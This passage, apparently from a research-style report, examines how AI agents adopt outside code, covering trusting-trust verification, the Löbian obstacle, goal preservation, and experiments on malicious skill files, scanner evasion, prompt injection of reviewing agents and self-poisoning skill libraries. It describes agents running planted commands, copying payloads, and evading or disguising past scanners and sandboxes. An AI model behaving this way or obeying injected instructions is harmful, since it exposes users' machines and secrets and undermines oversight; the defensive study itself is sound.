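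### Is there a second compiler for an AI system?

Much of the scaffold and many tools are ordinary software, so the second compiler can be an actual compiler. Model weights are harder to check this way. The training data and training program correspond most closely to source code, and the training run to compiling. Someone could repeat the run on different machines and compare the weights, but small differences in the order of arithmetic can change the result, so even an honest repetition may not match bit for bit. A match would also be less useful than it is for a compiler. It would be evidence that the weights came from the data, but people can't predict a model's behaviour by reading its training set as they can predict a compiler's by reading its source.

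The comparison works even less well when an older model wrote or selected some of the training data. That model then plays the same role as the compiler that built A. Replacing it with an independent model would produce different text even if both models were harmless, because no specification determines what either should write. Wheeler's second assumption therefore fails, and a mismatch means very little.

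A more practical substitute is a second AI reviewer from another supplier. This resembles N-version programming, which Wheeler discusses, where separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful packages and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same packages, the second reviewer adds nothing. Models trained on similar text could easily miss mostly the same packages.

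Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result barely weakens his method, because the method concerns only one input, the compiler's source, and two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-preserving Trojan horse by accident. This argument doesn't apply to AI reviewers, because they must judge an unlimited variety of code and also catch ordinary mistakes.

An agent could also ask a second model to write its own version of a downloaded file converter, then compare the two programs' outputs. This would expose many bugs, but it would miss a backdoor if no test file contained the trigger. Diverse double-compiling compares whole executables, so it would reveal extra instructions in the compiler being checked even if they never ran.

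### The Löbian obstacle

Wheeler's method and the second reviewer both check new code from outside. An agent that replaces itself, or hands control to a new planner, has to judge code that will do its own checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A *tiling agent* approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that any conclusion the later agents reach will be true.

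Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, in a formal system T (no longer Wheeler's compiler), that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, since part of the reason for building a successor is that it will find actions the agent has not thought of. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor acts only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
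2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The agent may be able to establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second looks obvious, but the agent cannot prove it in T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement, it would also prove 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

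If T proves □φ → φ, then adding the axiom that φ is false gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the larger system is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

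The agent acts on each proof in T as it finds it, yet it can't approve a successor on the ground that the successor will do the same. It therefore turns down a good successor, though nothing in the argument makes it accept a bad one. This problem doesn't arise for most outside code. A file converter, for example, doesn't prove theorems before it acts, so an agent can try to prove facts about what the converter does without having to trust its reasoning. The problem can arise with a downloaded planner that chooses its own actions, or with a new version of the gate.

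### Partial remedies

The agent can use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. After a hundred generations, though, the successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction that replaces the decreasing subscript with an unspecified constant, so successors do not have to grow weaker. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved and left open what criterion an agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

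*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, made progress with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, refines them over time and, in a precise sense, comes to trust its own later estimates. The guarantee holds in the long run but gives no date by which the trust becomes justified, which limits its use for an agent that must decide now whether to install an update.

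An easier option is for the agent to prove only that the successor will keep the same rule (never act without a proof in T) and will install only successors that also keep it. This proof is about the successor's procedure, so the agent doesn't have to prove that T is reliable. But the agent gets no general proof that the procedure leads to safe actions, and none of its successors can move to a better logic.

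The obstacle also changes if the same party approves every successor. A gate that reasons in T₁ can approve an agent that reasons in T₀, and each of its replacements, without running out of levels, because the agents it approves never replace the gate itself. However, the gate's own logic must then stay fixed, or someone else must approve changes to it.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't block today's language-model agents, because they adopt changes based on test results or a model's opinion rather than requiring proofs. But a similar difficulty arises when an agent has its own model review that model's replacement. The agent has to rely on the model's judgement being sound, and that judgement can't provide independent evidence of its own soundness.

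### Vingean reflection

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't work out exactly what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. The corresponding rule in tiling-agent theory is that an agent should refer to its successor's actions only in statements about all of them, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe".

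It is easy to be wrong about what a stranger's code is designed to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers had written the part that scored positions, so they knew what it was searching for. If someone had reversed the sign of every score, the machine would have searched just as efficiently for ways to lose. An agent that adopts an outside planner therefore needs evidence about what the planner searches for as well as how well it searches. Benchmarks mostly measure skill. They are evidence about the planner's goals only in situations like those tested, and an attacker can make it pursue different goals in other situations.

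### Why an agent might protect its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable agents would mostly protect their goals without being told to. An agent with a utility function can predict what would happen if the function changed. One of his examples is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered its utility function so that it enjoyed burning them, it would destroy the books it now wants to preserve. That outcome is terrible by its present goals, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

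Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which an agent might change its own utility function. The agent might care directly about what that function is, or might save resources by forgetting part of a very large one. It might also gain from a change that other agents can see, for example by becoming vengeful to deter attacks.

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter turned the argument into mathematics in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action has two parts, something that the agent does in the world and a choice of the code that it will run next. The agent values an action by

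value = expected [utility of the next step + γ × value of what follows],

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The formula leaves two questions open: which utility function scores the future, and which code the agent expects to be running by then.

Different answers produce very different agents. Suppose an agent's goal is to convert records correctly, and it expects to convert 1,000 of them. A patch would convert one extra record straight away, then replace the goal with one that awards a million points for doing nothing. With the discount γ ignored, the three kinds of agent in the paper make these calculations:

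| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Code it expects to run | Value with the patch | Value without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The new code | About 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Adopts |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current code | 1,001 | 1,000 | Adopts |
| Realistic | Its current one | The new code | 1 | 1,000 | Rejects |

The hedonistic agent accepts the patch because the new goal is easy to satisfy. The ignorant agent has the right goal but doesn't account for how the patch will change its own later behaviour, so a bonus of a single record is enough to make it accept the patch. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted.

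Everitt and his co-authors prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its later actions remain as good as those the original policy would have chosen, whatever code it has adopted in the meantime. Both sets of actions are judged by the agent's original utility function and beliefs. The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that don't make its actions worse by that standard. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

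The proof assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which code it runs. A supplier who sends a harmful update only to agents running a particular version would violate this assumption.

### Goal preservation and outside code

An agent that tries to keep its goals can still adopt code that destroys them, because its choices, like the Gödel machine's, depend on how accurate its beliefs are. Suppose a converter would bring a gain of 50 units, and a backdoor in it would cause a loss of 10,000. If the agent puts the probability of a backdoor at 0.1%, the expected loss is 10 units, so adopting the converter is rational. If 1% of such converters actually have backdoors, the expected loss is 100 units, which exceeds the gain even though nothing is wrong with the agent's goals. Goal preservation gives the agent a reason to inspect the code but doesn't make the inspection accurate.

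Small errors of judgement can also build up. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak examined imperfect versions of Everitt's agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). When an agent sometimes chose a slightly suboptimal action, self-modification could make its performance deteriorate exponentially, because a poor choice of new code leads to poorer choices later. An inaccurate model of the world did not cause growing misalignment in their analysis. These worst-case results about abstract agents don't give a rate of deterioration for real ones, but they show how much the reassuring theorem depends on perfect choices.

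The damage is harder to repair if adopted code alters the standard the agent uses to judge later changes. The realistic agent judges them by its *current* utility function, which after a successful attack is the attacker's. By Omohundro's argument, the agent then has a reason to protect its new goals, including from a rollback to the old ones.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent accepts an update if the new standard agrees with the present one in at least 95% of cases. If each of 20 updates preserves 95% of the remaining agreement with the original standard, every update passes, but agreement with the original falls to about 36%. Comparing each candidate with the original would stop the drift much earlier, but this requires a copy of the original that the updates cannot change.

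All of this fits today's agents only loosely. A language-model agent has no explicit utility function to guard. Its aims come from its weights, instructions and memory, and outside text can affect them without the agent considering a change of goal. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation learned from a rating that refunds worked, without ever deciding to value high ratings above its employer's money. Such an agent resembles the ignorant type more than the realistic one, so designers have little reason to rely on Omohundro's drive as a defence.

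### Does self-design remove every fixed point?

Lin and colleagues (2026) present the strongest version of this worry. They use *self-design* for changes an agent makes to its own structure, including its workflows, its permission checks and the procedure by which it generates and selects further changes. A guardrail built into that structure becomes another part the agent can optimise. They call the result *optimizer-optimizee collapse* because the system making the improvements is also the system being improved. A conventional agent's weights and tools stay fixed between releases and can serve as a reference. They argue that a self-evolving agent has no fixed reference, because even the code that verifies and defends it can change.

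They distinguish self-design from training in which a model judges its own data, arguing that such training doesn't modify the judging mechanism. That doesn't seem to hold when the same weights generate the examples and score them, because every training update then also changes the judge. The collapse could therefore begin in the weights even if the system's scaffold never changes.

The collapse happens only if the agent can write to everything, however, and a designer can prevent that. A gate that runs under a separate account or on another machine, with its own tests and record of decisions, stays fixed however often the agent rewrites itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still depend on external benchmarks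 and human-designed evaluation criteria. The reason is partly practical. In the 2023 and 2024 studies they cite, models that revised their own work stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often made their reasoning worse. Newer models may need less outside feedback, which would give developers one less reason to keep the evaluation outside the agent.

Some designs already let the evaluation change. Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators evolve along with the agents, within limited periods that keep the target reasonably stable. Lin and colleagues' warning applies much more strongly to such a system, unless something outside it also checks the evaluators.

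An external gate has to cover every route by which a change can become permanent. In a case study of Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-evolution, Lin and colleagues report that its security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that came through the agent's own updates. They explain that having a scanner does not guarantee that it adequately covers that route. Moving such a scanner to another machine would protect it from tampering but leave the route open.

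The gate also has to check the code that will actually run. Wheeler considers a compromised computer that shows the tester a clean compiler while running a different one, and he proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from storage. Similarly, an agent that can't rewrite the gate can still get different code past it if the gate relies on the agent's own summary of a patch or on test results the agent reports. Even with complete and accurate information, the gate may be wrong, especially about candidates that respond to its decisions, like those Moser and colleagues construct.

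In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) drew a more modest lesson from Thompson's lecture: people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent technical and procedural limits on what those systems can do. An agent with no means of sending money can't send any, whatever its code or goals have become. These limits also need a fixed point, but a simpler one, because they don't have to tell good code from bad.

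Even a well-isolated gate needs occasional changes. If its maintainers ask the agent to write them, the agent gains indirect write access to the gate. A compromised agent could then add a flaw that would remain after the agent is replaced, much as Thompson's rules remained in the compiler after he removed them from its source. Wheeler's method suggests building and checking the gate with at least one set of tools that the agent has never modified.

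## Experiments: whether agents and scanners recognise harmful code

The theorems do not rule out an imperfect gate that catches most harmful code, and experiments can measure how close existing gates come to this. Using the agent's own language model as the gate adds the least work, because the model usually has to read a repository anyway before turning it into a tool.

### Harmful code inside popular projects

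Shao and colleagues tested six models in this role. They placed 371 samples of harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold. They had another language model judge whether each sample would fit and, if so, rewrite a file around it so as to hide it from other models. The team dropped insertions that could do no real damage. They then gave each tampered project to a model as one long text and asked it to package the project as a tool that agents could call.

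The models packaged nearly all of the 371 samples. GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B each refused one (0.27%), while GPT-4o-mini refused 2.16%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 2.70% and Qwen2.5-72B 4.85%. Qwen3-235B refused the most, at 27 samples (7.28%). These figures may be too high, because the model that scored the answers counted any sign of attention to security as a refusal.

However, the researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's README file, its introductory documentation, and to use the code only for reference, so a model that followed these instructions had little reason to examine the altered file. When the researchers also told the models to assess the project's safety and refuse to package it if it was unsafe, refusal rates rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Shao and colleagues conclude that models assume code is safe unless they are asked to check it,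 and that asking activates an ability they already have. They attribute Qwen2.5-72B's much smaller improvement to its weaker understanding of code.

Another explanation is that the request made the models refuse more projects of every kind. Shao and colleagues give no refusal rate for clean projects alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the 69% refusal rate comes from recognising harmful code. If a model also refused 60% of clean projects, its refusals would be a poor guide to which projects were harmful. Even at a 69% refusal rate, about 115 of the 371 samples would get through.

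Supplying whole repositories as text could bias the result in either direction. A few harmful lines are easy to miss in a very long text, and the models could not search the files, run a scanner or try the code in a sandbox, as a working agent often can. But the models were given the harmful lines, whereas an agent that chooses which files to open might never see them.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Later models are better at analysing code, which should help when someone asks them to look for problems. It is less obvious that they would look without being asked.

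### Skill files with a harmful first step

A test with somewhat newer models gives little reason to expect this. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, started from 471 Linux commands in a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a set-up step that the agent had to run before any other work.

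The researchers put one file at a time into a repository and asked a coding agent to review the available skills, then build a simple web app there. They tested Google's Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash and Alibaba's Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus. Both agents could run commands without human approval.

Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI went along with the harmful step 95.5–96.1% of the time and Qwen Code 71.6–74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three judge models, and the higher one adds clear commitments that the vote missed. Which model wrote the description made little difference. The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 112 runs (1.99%). When the attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step, or had mentioned it and carried on with the web app. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step because the step was unrelated to the task.

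"Went along with" mostly means that the agent announced that it would run the command. Yang and colleagues could confirm execution in only one run, and they attribute this to a 120-second time limit and a restrictive sandbox. The announcements are a reasonable measure of whether the agent recognised the danger, but they don't show how many commands would have worked.

The labels for Qwen Code are also less certain than the narrow range suggests. The three judge models individually put its rate at 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%, and they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes. This gave an estimate of 70.9% (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.7%), so the majority vote seems about right even though no single judge was reliable.

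Every run used a harmful command, so the experiment can't directly show whether the agents treated harmful steps differently from harmless ones. The breakdown by type of attack gives a partial answer. Gemini CLI's rate stayed between 88% and 98% for all eleven types, which suggests that the content of the command hardly mattered. Qwen Code's rate fell from 87.2% for commands that gain initial access to 38.5% for commands that send data out of the system. The drop may reflect caution, or sending data out may have looked irrelevant to building a web app.

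The study used one task and one way of presenting the command, so 96% isn't a general rate of compromise. Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because real attackers could be more inventive. That claim seems too strong, because the request to review the skills first also encouraged the agents to follow them. The low rate of explicit recognition is more informative, and it agrees with what Shao and colleagues found when they didn't mention safety.

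### Scanners, model reviewers and observed runs

If agents seldom check code unprompted, a separate system can check it before they use it. A static scanner examines a skill's files without running them, usually by searching for known suspicious patterns. A language-model reviewer reads the files and judges whether they are harmful. A behavioural test runs the skill in a sandbox and records its effects.

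In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, and used them to test eight scanners that rely on patterns, language models or both. The researchers then disguised the skills in two ways that changed how they looked but not what they did. With the more effective disguise, each scanner missed over 90% of the skills it had previously flagged.

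The researchers selected the skills in this collection from published lists of known threats, so it suits tests of evasion but not of how well scanners find new attacks. To save computing costs, they also tested the two scanners that relied most on language models on only 100 of the skills, chosen at random.

SkillDetonate, the behavioural test that Ji and colleagues built, has an agent carry out the skill in a sandbox. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing access keys, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents. The system then follows the marker through files, running programs and the agent's context. It raises an alarm if marked data reaches an unapproved outside address, or if the skill writes outside the permitted folders or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

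To measure detection, the researchers used 150 synthetic attacks and 622 real malicious skills from two other collections. They compared SkillDetonate with a scanner from Cisco and with a model reviewer. The reviewer used the same agent and model as SkillDetonate, but the researchers only asked it whether each skill was malicious. Table cells with two figures show one for each disguise.

| | Cisco's scanner | Model reviewer | SkillDetonate |
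|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks caught, undisguised | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
| Synthetic attacks caught, disguised | 5.3%, 24% | 52.0%, 78.7% | 96.7%, 95.3% |
| Real attacks caught, undisguised | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Real attacks caught, disguised | 10.1%, 9.6% | 79.4%, 56.6% | 83.8%, 90.5% |
| Harmless skills flagged, undisguised | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmless skills flagged, disguised | 2%, 30% | 4%, 38% | 4%, 0% |
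| Time per skill | 21 s | 38 s | 153 s |

SkillDetonate caught about 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones, averaged over the undisguised and disguised versions. Disguise hardly affects it, because even a disguised skill can't steal a file without something reading the file and sending it somewhere. When the researchers added a disguise that another team had designed, the average for synthetic attacks fell only to 94.8%.

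Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real, undisguised attacks and took about a seventh of the time. A fast scanner is therefore worth running to catch such attacks. It is a poor final check, because an attacker can download the same scanner and revise a skill until it passes.

The 87% detection rate may overstate SkillDetonate's performance, because it excludes 81 of the 703 skills in the collection of real attacks. Ji and colleagues left these out because they could not reproduce their effects in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that their figure is therefore a lower bound, since the obstacles were engineering problems. But a user who relied on the same sandbox would face the same obstacles. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

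Ji and colleagues also looked at why running skills in a sandbox missed attacks. In most cases the agent read the harmful instruction and didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe, though another agent might have carried it out. Other skills needed a live server or an account that the sandbox did not provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute time limit. A skill can also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it is. A deliberate trigger can defeat an observed run, as it can other tests.

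Following the marker mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network.

### When the reviewer reads the attack

A pattern scanner only compares text with its rules. A language model receives the user's request and the code under review in the same context, and it may follow an instruction it finds in the code. *Prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in material a model will read. A reviewer can't avoid this risk by skipping comments and documentation, because a skill's written instructions are part of what needs checking.

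A reviewer can wrongly judge harmful code to be safe, but a reviewing agent that can run commands can also do direct damage. AI Now, a policy research institute, describes a proof of concept in which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf targeted agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asks such an agent to check an untrusted codebase, instructions hidden in the codebase lead the agent to run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent this. A review can therefore do harm even if the user then decides not to adopt the code.

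AI Now argues that developers can't fix this flaw within the models, because current models have no dependable way to separate data from instructions. A proof of concept can't establish that claim, because it shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it succeeds or whether future models could resist it. The institute's advice, which doesn't depend on the claim, is to avoid using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems.

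One way to follow this advice is to give the reviewer no tools, passwords or network connection, and to accept only a verdict in a fixed format. An injected instruction could then cause a wrong verdict but could not take over the machine. The gate would still need other evidence before accepting the code. Asking a person to approve each of the reviewer's actions is a weaker protection, and AI Now warns that people in a hurry tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

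SkillDetonate also has an agent read hostile text, but its verdict comes from the operating system's records rather than the agent's opinion. An injected instruction could not remove a file transfer from those records, but it might persuade the agent to stop before anything harmful happens, and the skill would then pass.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a static scanner that reduces the language model's influence. The model translates a skill's written instructions into a small set of program-like operations, such as reading a file or sending data to an address. The scanner combines these with the skill's code and uses fixed rules to check where data could go. In one example, the instructions for editing a presentation require a "backup" after each edit, and the backup script sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine and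 legitimate scripts also send files, so the leak is clear only when the scanner checks the instruction and the script together. An injected instruction could not alter the scanner's rules, though it could still distort the model's translation.

### What an alarm means

A scanner's results on a balanced test set can be very misleading about how it will perform on a marketplace. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Averaged over five language models, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills and classified 85.6% of all the skills correctly. Because the two groups were the same size, the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each group, so the scanner must have cleared 76% of the harmless skills and wrongly flagged 24%. About 80% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

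Malicious skills are much rarer on a real marketplace. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 among 66,157 skills on ClawHub, or 0.95%, which leaves out any that their search missed. If the scanner performed as it did in the test, 10,000 skills with this share of malicious ones would give the following results:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 2,377 |
| No alarm | 5 | 7,528 |
| Total | 95 | 9,905 |

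Fewer than 4% of the 2,467 alarms would be correct. The scanner is no worse than before, but harmless skills now outnumber malicious ones by about a hundred to one, and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

In general, let s be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are correct = s × d / [s × d + (1 − s) × f]

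When malicious skills are rare, the share of alarms that are correct is roughly s × d / f. Halving the false-alarm rate f nearly doubles that share, whereas raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% barely changes it. The next table applies the formula to Zhao and colleagues' scanner and to SkillDetonate's averages. The lowest malicious share in the table, 0.16%, comes from a study, cited by Yang and colleagues, that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

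| Scanner | Correct alarms if 50% of skills are malicious | If 0.95% are | If 0.16% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95.2%, wrongly flags 24% | 80% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Catches 87.3%, wrongly flags 2% | 98% | 29% | 6.5% |

SkillDetonate's false-alarm rate of 2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three false alarms among 150 harmless samples. If the samples are treated as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%. With 0.95% of skills malicious, anywhere from 13% to 68% of alarms could then be correct.

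A pass can be more informative than an alarm. In the example with 10,000 skills, only 5 of the 7,533 that pass are malicious, so a pass lowers the risk from 0.95% to about 0.06%. But this assumes that the scanner catches 95% of malicious skills. If every malicious skill were disguised and the scanner caught only 10% of them, as Cisco's did, about 85 of the 95 would pass. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the risk for a skill that passed would then be about 0.9%, almost the same as before the scan.

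Running the slower behavioural test only on skills that the static scanner flags can reduce false alarms. Testing the 2,467 flagged skills at 153 seconds each would take about 105 hours, compared with 425 hours for all 10,000. If the two methods made independent mistakes, both would flag about 79 malicious skills and 48 harmless ones, so 62% of the final alarms would be correct. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since an honest skill that uploads files could trigger both. This arrangement also lets through every disguised skill that the static scanner misses, which weakens protection against the most careful attackers. Zhao and colleagues used a similar sequence, followed by manual checks, to confirm their 627 malicious skills.

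How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. A marketplace can't remove a quarter of its harmless skills, and a user who sees 27 alarms for every real attack will probably start to ignore them. An agent that has found several suitable file converters loses little by rejecting a harmless one and trying the next. When only one tool will do the job, rejecting it means failing the task, so the agent's designers have a reason to let it override the alarm.

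## Experiments: what harmful code does once an agent has stored it

Deleting a malicious skill from an agent's library removes the harmful code only if no other skill contains it. Agents that write their own tools often use stored code as a model for new code. If they copy the harmful part into a new tool, it stays in the library after the original skill is deleted.

### Reusing code and rewriting it

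An agent can either reuse a stranger's file converter, calling it by name and running the code unchanged, or rewrite it, using the source as an example for a new tool that fits the task. Rewriting may be less safe than it sounds, because the agent chooses every line but may still carry over some that the task doesn't need.

Reuse is fairly easy to trace. The converter's name appears in the agent's logs, and the harmful file is the one the supplier published, so a public warning about that file is enough to find it. Harmful code is harder to trace after the agent rewrites it, because the agent's version is in a different file under a different name, and the original converter may never have run.

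In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents copy harmful code in this way. They call the effect *self-poisoning* because the agent itself writes, stores and runs the harmful tool. (They are a different team from the one behind the Statistical Gödel Machine.)

### Eight planted skills in a library of 240

The researchers assembled an agent from published components. For each task, the system retrieved the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task and showed the agent their source code. The agent then wrote a new tool, ran it and stored it for later tasks. It could not call the retrieved skills by name, so a new tool could be infected only if the agent rewrote harmful code into it.

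The library started with 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. Each planted skill looked like ordinary helper code worth copying but contained a *payload*, the part that does the harm. The main payload collected secrets from the machine and sent them to a server. For the test, the secrets were fake credentials and the server ran on the same computer.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from public Python projects. Wu and colleagues used a keyword filter, fixed in advance, to select the 153 reports that mentioned programming tools. As a control, they repeated the runs with versions of the eight skills that had neither the payload nor the inducement to copy. In the control runs, the measure counts similar but harmless helper code.

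| Model | Tasks on which the agent stored a new malicious skill | Control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% |

Each model added between 31 and 64 malicious skills to the original eight. In nearly all the copies, the payload ran and contacted the test server.

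A planted skill was among the five retrieved on 78.4% of tasks, whichever model the agent used. When one was retrieved, the model copied it between 25.9% of the time (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53.3% of the time (DeepSeek). For DeepSeek, multiplying the two rates (0.784 × 0.533) gives the 41.8% in the table. Model size was a poor predictor of the copying rate. Devstral, with 22 billion parameters, copied almost as often as DeepSeek, which has about 1.6 trillion.

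When the researchers gave DeepSeek the payload without the inducement to copy, it still stored a malicious skill of its own on 11.1% of tasks. They conclude that the weakness comes from an ordinary habit of imitating examples, which the inducement only strengthens. This figure is harder to interpret because the same measure found matching helper code on 13.7% of DeepSeek's tasks in the control, where the library contained nothing harmful. So 11.1% is roughly the rate at which DeepSeek copies helper code of any kind. That fits the researchers' explanation, since a habit of copying would not distinguish harmful helpers from harmless ones. But the measure matches patterns in the code, so some of the 11.1% may be code that only resembles the payload. The researchers also ran this test only on DeepSeek. Four of the other five models had control rates below 5% and might copy the payload much less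 often without the inducement.

### How much the rates depend on the set-up

The agent in the experiment had to write a new tool for every task and always saw five examples, which gave it far more opportunities to copy harmful code into new tools than many real agents would have. Agents that mostly call existing skills, or solve tasks without writing tools, would have fewer such opportunities.

The rate also depended on how closely the planted skills matched the task. DeepSeek's rate was 84% on tasks from pytest, a testing tool whose function closely resembles what the planted skills claimed to do, but 16% on the web framework Django and zero on the algebra package SymPy. Over all 500 tasks, without the keyword filter, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. On a second set of problem reports, SWE-bench Pro, its rate fell to 24.6% while MiniMax's rose to 30.7%, so the table does not reliably rank the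 models.

An attacker can improve the match without knowing anything about the victim. When Wu and colleagues rewrote only the names and descriptions of the planted skills to suit one kind of task, the rates on those tasks rose. The highest was 86.7%, for Qwen on pytest tasks, but that figure comes from just 15 tasks, and Qwen copied the harmless versions on 46.7% of them.

A library of 240 skills is tiny compared with a public marketplace, where eight planted skills would face much more competition for the five places. The experiments support this, since DeepSeek's rate rose from 41.8% to 60.1% when the researchers cut the harmless skills from 232 to 64. Dilution is a limited defence, however, because a single planted skill among the 232 harmless ones was enough for a rate of 19.6%.

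Changing the agent's scaffold made little difference. The researchers ran DeepSeek inside OpenHands and Claude Code, two coding agents that people use for real work, and found rates similar to those in their own set-up. There is less evidence on closed models, because most of the six main models have weights that anyone can download.

### After the planted skills are gone

To test whether deleting the planted skills would end the infection, Wu and colleagues let the library change over several rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and the researchers then replaced half of the skills they had not planted with a random selection of the tools the agent had just written. After the first round, they deleted all eight planted skills and ran five more rounds.

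Qwen's rate almost doubled, from about 35% to 68%, although the library no longer contained anything the attacker had written. In a parallel run that kept the planted skills, it reached a slightly lower 66.7%. Gemma's rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's stayed close to where it started. These three models remained infected. GPT-OSS's rate halved over the five rounds, while MiniMax's and DeepSeek's dropped almost to zero as soon as the planted skills were gone.

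DeepSeek had copied the planted skills most often, so a tendency to copy can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point to the kind of tools each model wrote. Qwen and Gemma wrote general-purpose helpers that matched many later tasks, and their infected tools kept reappearing among the five examples. DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote tools specific to the task at hand, and over the five rounds neither model was shown one of its own infected tools again on any of 765 tasks. This is awkward for designers because a skill library is meant to collect reusable tools, the kind that kept reappearing here.

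When infected tools did reappear, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS agents copied them 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as the attacker's originals, and Devstral agents copied them about equally often. The researchers do not establish why, but code in a model's own style may be easier for it to imitate.

### A formula for the spread

Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a branching process, a standard model for epidemics and family names. Each infected skill has some average number of infected "offspring" in the next round:

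ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the probability that the agent copies the harmful pattern when it sees an infected skill, q is the number of tasks per round for which retrieval returns that skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that survive into the next library. The infection dies out if ρ stays below 1 and tends to grow if ρ is above 1.

As an invented example, suppose that retrieval brings up each infected skill on three tasks per round, that the agent copies it 60% of the time, and that half of the new skills survive. Then

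ρ = 0.6 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.9

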